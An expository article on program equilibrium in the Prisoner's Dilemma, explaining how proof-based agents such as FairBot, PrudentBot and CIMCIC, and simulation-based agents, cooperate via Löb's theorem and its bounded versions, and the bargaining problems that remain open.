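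Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that two programs that cooperate only when their texts are identical will both defect if one contains an extra comment, even though the computer ignores it. J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee each invented such a program in the 1980s. According to LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, Howard wrote his in BASIC and McAfee wrote his as a formula of recursion theory, so the two programs would have defected against each other. A program could include a list of acceptable opponents, but then two programs would cooperate only if each programmer had anticipated the other's program.

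### Cooperating because of a proof

FairBot looks for a proof about what its opponent does, however the opponent's code is written:

```
def FairBot(opponent):
    if PA proves "opponent(FairBot) = C":
        return "C"
    return "D"
```

If PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Barasz and colleagues call such a program unexploitable.

Less obviously, two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Slepnev first proved in an unpublished draft. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, so it might seem that neither could find a proof and both would defect. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, put a version of this case to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, and around 95% expected defection.

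The proof works for two FairBots with different code. Let P be the statement "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2", and let Q be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". PA can prove each of these lines:

1. □Q → P, because FairBot 1 cooperates if PA proves Q.
2. □P → Q, because FairBot 2 cooperates if PA proves P.
3. (□P and □Q) → (P and Q), from lines 1 and 2.
4. □(P and Q) → (□P and □Q), because a proof of "P and Q" yields a proof of each half.
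5. □(P and Q) → (P and Q), from lines 3 and 4.
6. P and Q, from line 5 by Löb's theorem.

PA therefore proves that both programs cooperate, so both searches succeed. The proof does not assume that the two programs are equal or that either is a copy of the other. They can be written in different programming languages and can even use different formal theories, as long as the theories share enough basic reasoning about proofs.

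The kind of proof the programs look for breaks the apparent tie between cooperation and defection. Critch and colleagues also consider a program that cooperates unless it proves that its opponent will defect. Two of these programs defect against each other, by the same argument with C and D exchanged, even though the rule sounds more generous than FairBot's.

FairBot needs one fact about the actual game, its opponent's move, and doesn't compare cooperating with what would have happened if it had defected. A causal agent with a proof that its opponent cooperates would use the rewrite PD(x, C), which gives 3 for defecting and 2 for cooperating, and so would defect. But a FairBot opponent would then not have cooperated, and no such proof would have existed.

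Critch imagines two FairBots running in separate rooms and printing their moves at the same moment. Neither move can affect the other, so a causal theorist would say that either FairBot could gain by printing D instead. Critch answers that no program gets 3 against FairBot. This is a claim about all the programs that somebody could submit, so it doesn't depend on an impossible supposition. It shows that a programmer was right to submit FairBot, but it doesn't give a FairBot that has already found its proof a reason to cooperate. A causal theorist may still say that the programmer did well to give FairBot an irrational rule.

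### Opponents that cooperate anyway

FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it gets 2 when it could have had 3. The rule that replaced every provably equivalent subprogram could lead to the same loss, but there the agent mistook the opponent for a copy. FairBot is right about what its opponent will do, but doesn't check whether the opponent would still cooperate if FairBot defected.

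PrudentBot adds a second condition. Let DefectBot be the program that always defects, and let PA+1 be PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent.

```
def PrudentBot(opponent):
    if (PA proves "opponent(PrudentBot) = C" and
            PA+1 proves "opponent(DefectBot) = D"):
        return "C"
    return "D"
```

An unconditional cooperator also cooperates with DefectBot, so it fails the second test, and PrudentBot defects against it and gets 3. The test checks what the opponent does against a program that really defects, instead of what it would do under the impossible supposition that PrudentBot defected.

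The second test needs the stronger theory. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA doesn't prove that DefectBot cooperates. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates, and FairBot would cooperate. So PA can't prove that FairBot defects here without proving its own consistency, but PA+1 can prove this. Once FairBot has passed this test, PrudentBot's cooperation depends only on a proof that FairBot cooperates, so the six-line argument applies again, as it does to two PrudentBots.

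Barasz and colleagues prove that if a proof-based program considers only how its opponent acts toward it, it can't provably cooperate with FairBot and also defect against an unconditional cooperator. If PA proves that the program cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates with the program. Both opponents therefore provably cooperate with the program, and it has no other information to distinguish them.

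Some readers may think it unkind to defect against a program that always cooperates. Barasz and colleagues reply with the example of someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and infect others. The virus could mutate and make its host much sicker, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, yet nobody feels obliged to cooperate in return by spreading it.

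FairBot and PrudentBot also treat two opponents alike if PA proves that those opponents make the same move against every program. This follows from their design, so they never have to check whether the opponents are equivalent. An agent that searched for copies of itself would have to establish this kind of equivalence before acting.

Neither program is the best choice against every opponent, and no program could be, because for any program X there is an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with everything else. Barasz and colleagues describe a "TrollBot" that cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. It defects against PrudentBot because PrudentBot defects against DefectBot.

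### Proofs of limited length

These definitions can't be run as programs as written, because a search through all PA proofs may never end. Critch limits FairBot to proofs of at most k characters. Two of these FairBots cooperate if k is large enough, but proving this requires a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. If k is too small, they find no proof and defect.

Write □ₙP for "P has a proof of at most n characters", and let p(k) be a statement about programs with limit k, such as "two FairBots with limit k cooperate". Critch's theorem has this form:

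If the theory proves that □ₙp(k) → p(k) for every k, where n = f(k), then it proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

The condition is that f(k) must grow faster than e(c log k) for every constant c, where e(n) is a length sufficient to verify that a proof of n characters exists. The logarithm appears because the argument uses short proofs that mention the number k, and writing k takes about log k digits. (A limit of 10^100 characters takes only 101 digits to write.) The function e appears because the argument must also establish, inside the theory, that these short proofs exist. Critch expects e(n) to be roughly proportional to n in a well-designed system, in which case f(k) only has to outgrow log k. For FairBot, f(k) is k, which is far more than enough.

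A second theorem covers programs with different designs and different limits. Suppose each program cooperates whenever there is a proof of at most k + G(ℓ) characters that its opponent cooperates, where k is the program's own limit and ℓ is the length of the opponent's source code. If G is large enough, any two such programs cooperate once both limits exceed some threshold, which the theorem doesn't give. When e(n) is proportional to n, G(ℓ) = 7ℓ² satisfies Critch's condition. For an opponent with a thousand characters of code, G(ℓ) is then seven million characters.

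In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) worked in one particular formal theory, PA with names for the two moves, and had a computer check the whole argument. They proved a weaker bound on e(n), a polynomial of degree 16, which is still enough because (log k)^16 is eventually far smaller than k.

FairBot still defects if the opponent's code is so tangled that every proof of its cooperation exceeds the limit, much like the agent that failed to recognize its scrambled twin. Critch and colleagues see an advantage in this, because it rewards programs whose cooperation is easy to verify.

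PrudentBot is harder to limit, and Critch and colleagues left open whether a bounded version exists. Duclaux and colleagues construct one that uses the same limit k for both tests, and it correctly defects against an unconditional cooperator. But whether it cooperates with FairBot, or even with itself, depends on an open question about the lengths of proofs. To pass the second test, FairBot must provably defect against DefectBot, which requires a proof that FairBot's search through proofs of up to k characters fails. Such a proof implies that the theory has no contradiction of about that length, and nobody knows whether the theory can prove this in about k characters. If it can't, bounded PrudentBots defect against each other. A proof could show that the search fails by checking every text of up to k characters, but it would be far longer than k, so a much larger limit for the second test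 might restore cooperation.

### Do different designs cooperate with each other?

Programs each built to cooperate robustly might still fail to cooperate with one another. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) compared five designs, mostly in versions that don't limit proof length. The last two rows of this table first appear in this report.

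| Program | Cooperates if | Move against an unconditional cooperator | Move against a reworded version of itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-copy program | the texts are identical | D | D |
| FairBot | it proves that the opponent cooperates with it | C | C |
| PrudentBot | it also proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot | D | C |
| CIMCIC | it proves that if it cooperates, so does the opponent | C | C |
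| ε-grounded FairBot | the opponent cooperates in a simulation, or by chance with probability ε | C | C |

The exact-copy program cooperates with none of the others. The other four all cooperate with each other, and every pair of them is a program equilibrium, as long as the probability ε isn't too high and PrudentBot tolerates an opponent that occasionally cooperates with DefectBot by chance.

Critch and colleagues introduced CIMCIC, which stands for "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent". Of the five, it comes closest to reasoning about what depends on its choice. FairBot has to prove that its opponent cooperates, while CIMCIC only has to prove that its opponent cooperates if CIMCIC does. This condition holds if PA proves that the two players always make the same move. Two CIMCICs also cooperate with each other, because a proof that both cooperate would satisfy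 both conditions, and so Löb's theorem again provides one.

For CIMCIC, "if I cooperate, so does my opponent" amounts to F(C) = 2. All rewrites give the same value for F(C) when the agent cooperates, so an agent that cooperates for this reason doesn't need to know which rewrite is right. A misleading proof does no harm either, because a proof that CIMCIC defects would make it cooperate, as in playing chicken with the universe.

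But CIMCIC never determines F(D). An unconditional cooperator also satisfies the implication, because its cooperation follows from any assumption, so CIMCIC gets 2 when it could have gotten 3 by defecting. A program can cooperate safely using only a fact about the move it makes, but to know when to stop cooperating it needs a fact about the other move. PrudentBot uses the opponent's move against DefectBot as a substitute for that fact.

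A program can go wrong when it acts on an implication by making the premise false. A mirror image of CIMCIC, for example, defects if it proves that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's defection. Duclaux and colleagues proved that, with a high enough limit, this program defects against everyone, although Critch and colleagues thought it would cooperate with an unconditional cooperator. The cause is a spurious proof like the one in the 5-and-10 problem. A proof that the program defects would refute the premise and so prove the implication, which would make the program defect whoever the opponent is. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, so the program defects.

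### Simulating the opponent

Proofs are of little use against a program that nobody can analyze, such as a large neural network. Running the opponent is simpler, but two programs that each begin by running the other never finish. The ε-grounded FairBot, which Oesterheld published in 2019, avoids this by cooperating immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise it runs its opponent, with itself as the opponent's input, and copies the resulting move. When two of these programs play, each simulation may start another, but eventually one cooperates without simulating anything, and each program in the chain copies that move. If ε is 0.01, a chain contains 100 runs on average.

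A program that always defects can exploit the immediate cooperation. With the payoffs used here, it gets 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, or 1 + 2ε on average. If ε is at most 1/2, this is no more than the 2 it would get by cooperating.

The ε-grounded program and the original FairBot cooperate, which is surprising because the first runs its opponent and the second looks for proofs. By design, the ε-grounded program certainly cooperates if FairBot does, and FairBot cooperates if PA proves that the ε-grounded program cooperates. So if PA proves that the ε-grounded program cooperates, it does cooperate, and by Löb's theorem PA can prove that it cooperates. Oesterheld remarks that playing against this program is essentially like playing against a copy, although it shares no code with FairBot.

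With three players, each program has to simulate two others, so every simulation starts 2(1 − ε) more on average, and for small ε the number of simulations can grow without end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by letting the programs read a shared sequence of random numbers. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below ε. If there are none, it acts immediately. Otherwise it removes numbers from the start of the sequence and simulates all the players reading the rest. The simulated programs therefore have lower counts, so the process must end.

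Simulating only one randomly chosen opponent wouldn't be enough. Cooper and colleagues describe a three-player game in which player 1 can punish either of the others. If player 1 simulates player 2 and sees it defect, player 2 might be cheating, or it might be punishing player 3 for cheating in a simulation that player 2 ran. Player 1 can't tell whom to punish without seeing more of the history.

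The shared random numbers make simulation almost as powerful as comparing texts. Tennenholtz had proved a "folk theorem" for programs, which states that program equilibria can achieve any set of payoffs that the players could reach by choosing independently, perhaps at random, and that gives each player at least the minimum the others could hold that player to. Cooper and colleagues prove a similar result for simulation, provided that every player gets strictly more than that minimum. They also prove that, without shared random numbers, simulation can't achieve all the payoffs covered by Tennenholtz's theorem.

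### What the designer has to decide

None of these programs derives cooperation from the payoffs. FairBot's code doesn't refer to them, and two FairBots would still cooperate if mutual defection had a higher payoff than mutual cooperation. Someone who knew the payoffs chose which outcome the program should look for.

For an agent that starts from its utility, the twin Prisoner's Dilemma is unusually easy because the players have the same payoffs and can run the same program. In 2010, Slepnev remarked that making the payoffs slightly asymmetric seemed to break everything. The agents then maximize different quantities, and comparing their source code no longer proves that their moves match.

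The following Löbian argument can't replace the comparison. Suppose there were a short proof that the two agents' moves match. Each agent could then prove that cooperating yields more than defecting, and would therefore cooperate. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the agent picks the action with the highest utility in any theorem it finds. A proof in PA that the agent cooperates would have to rule out a further theorem such as "if the agent defects, it gets 42", which amounts to proving PA's consistency within PA. FairBot doesn't have this problem, because one proof is enough to make it cooperate and no later proof can change its move.

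Participants in the same discussion proposed an agent that cooperates if it finds a proof that cooperating is better, and defects otherwise. Slepnev thought this would probably work, for the usual Löbian reasons. But the code treats cooperation specially, so the agent isn't simply maximizing utility, and with more than two actions the programmer would have to decide which outcome to treat specially.

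The choice matters even in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. If the second player always cooperates and the first cooperates three times in four, the first gets 2.25 on average and the second gets 1.5. Both payoffs exceed the 1 that each player would get from mutual defection, so by Tennenholtz's theorem some program equilibrium produces them. Other equilibria give both players 2, or give the second player more than the first. Barasz and colleagues list choosing among such outcomes as an open problem. Programs like FairBot can turn other games into coordination or bargaining problems, but they provide no way to resolve them.

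A simple bargaining game shows why maximizing utility doesn't resolve them either. Two programs that can read each other's code each name a whole number of dollars. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets what its program named, and otherwise both get nothing. Two copies of a maximizing agent might name 5 each. But the agent's best reply to the one-line program `return 9` is 1, so it will name 1. The other player therefore does better by submitting `return 9` instead of the maximizer, so the two maximizers aren't a program equilibrium.

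An agent can protect itself by refusing anything less than what it considers fair, but then it needs a standard of fairness. Slepnev argued that a utility maximizer able to play every game well against itself would provide a unique solution to every bargaining problem, and thought it very unlikely that one exists. Without a common standard, two proof-based programs can fail to cooperate, much as two exact-copy programs do. If one cooperates only on a proof that its opponent accepts equal payoffs, and the other only on a proof that its opponent accepts 1.5, neither finds the proof it needs, and both defect.
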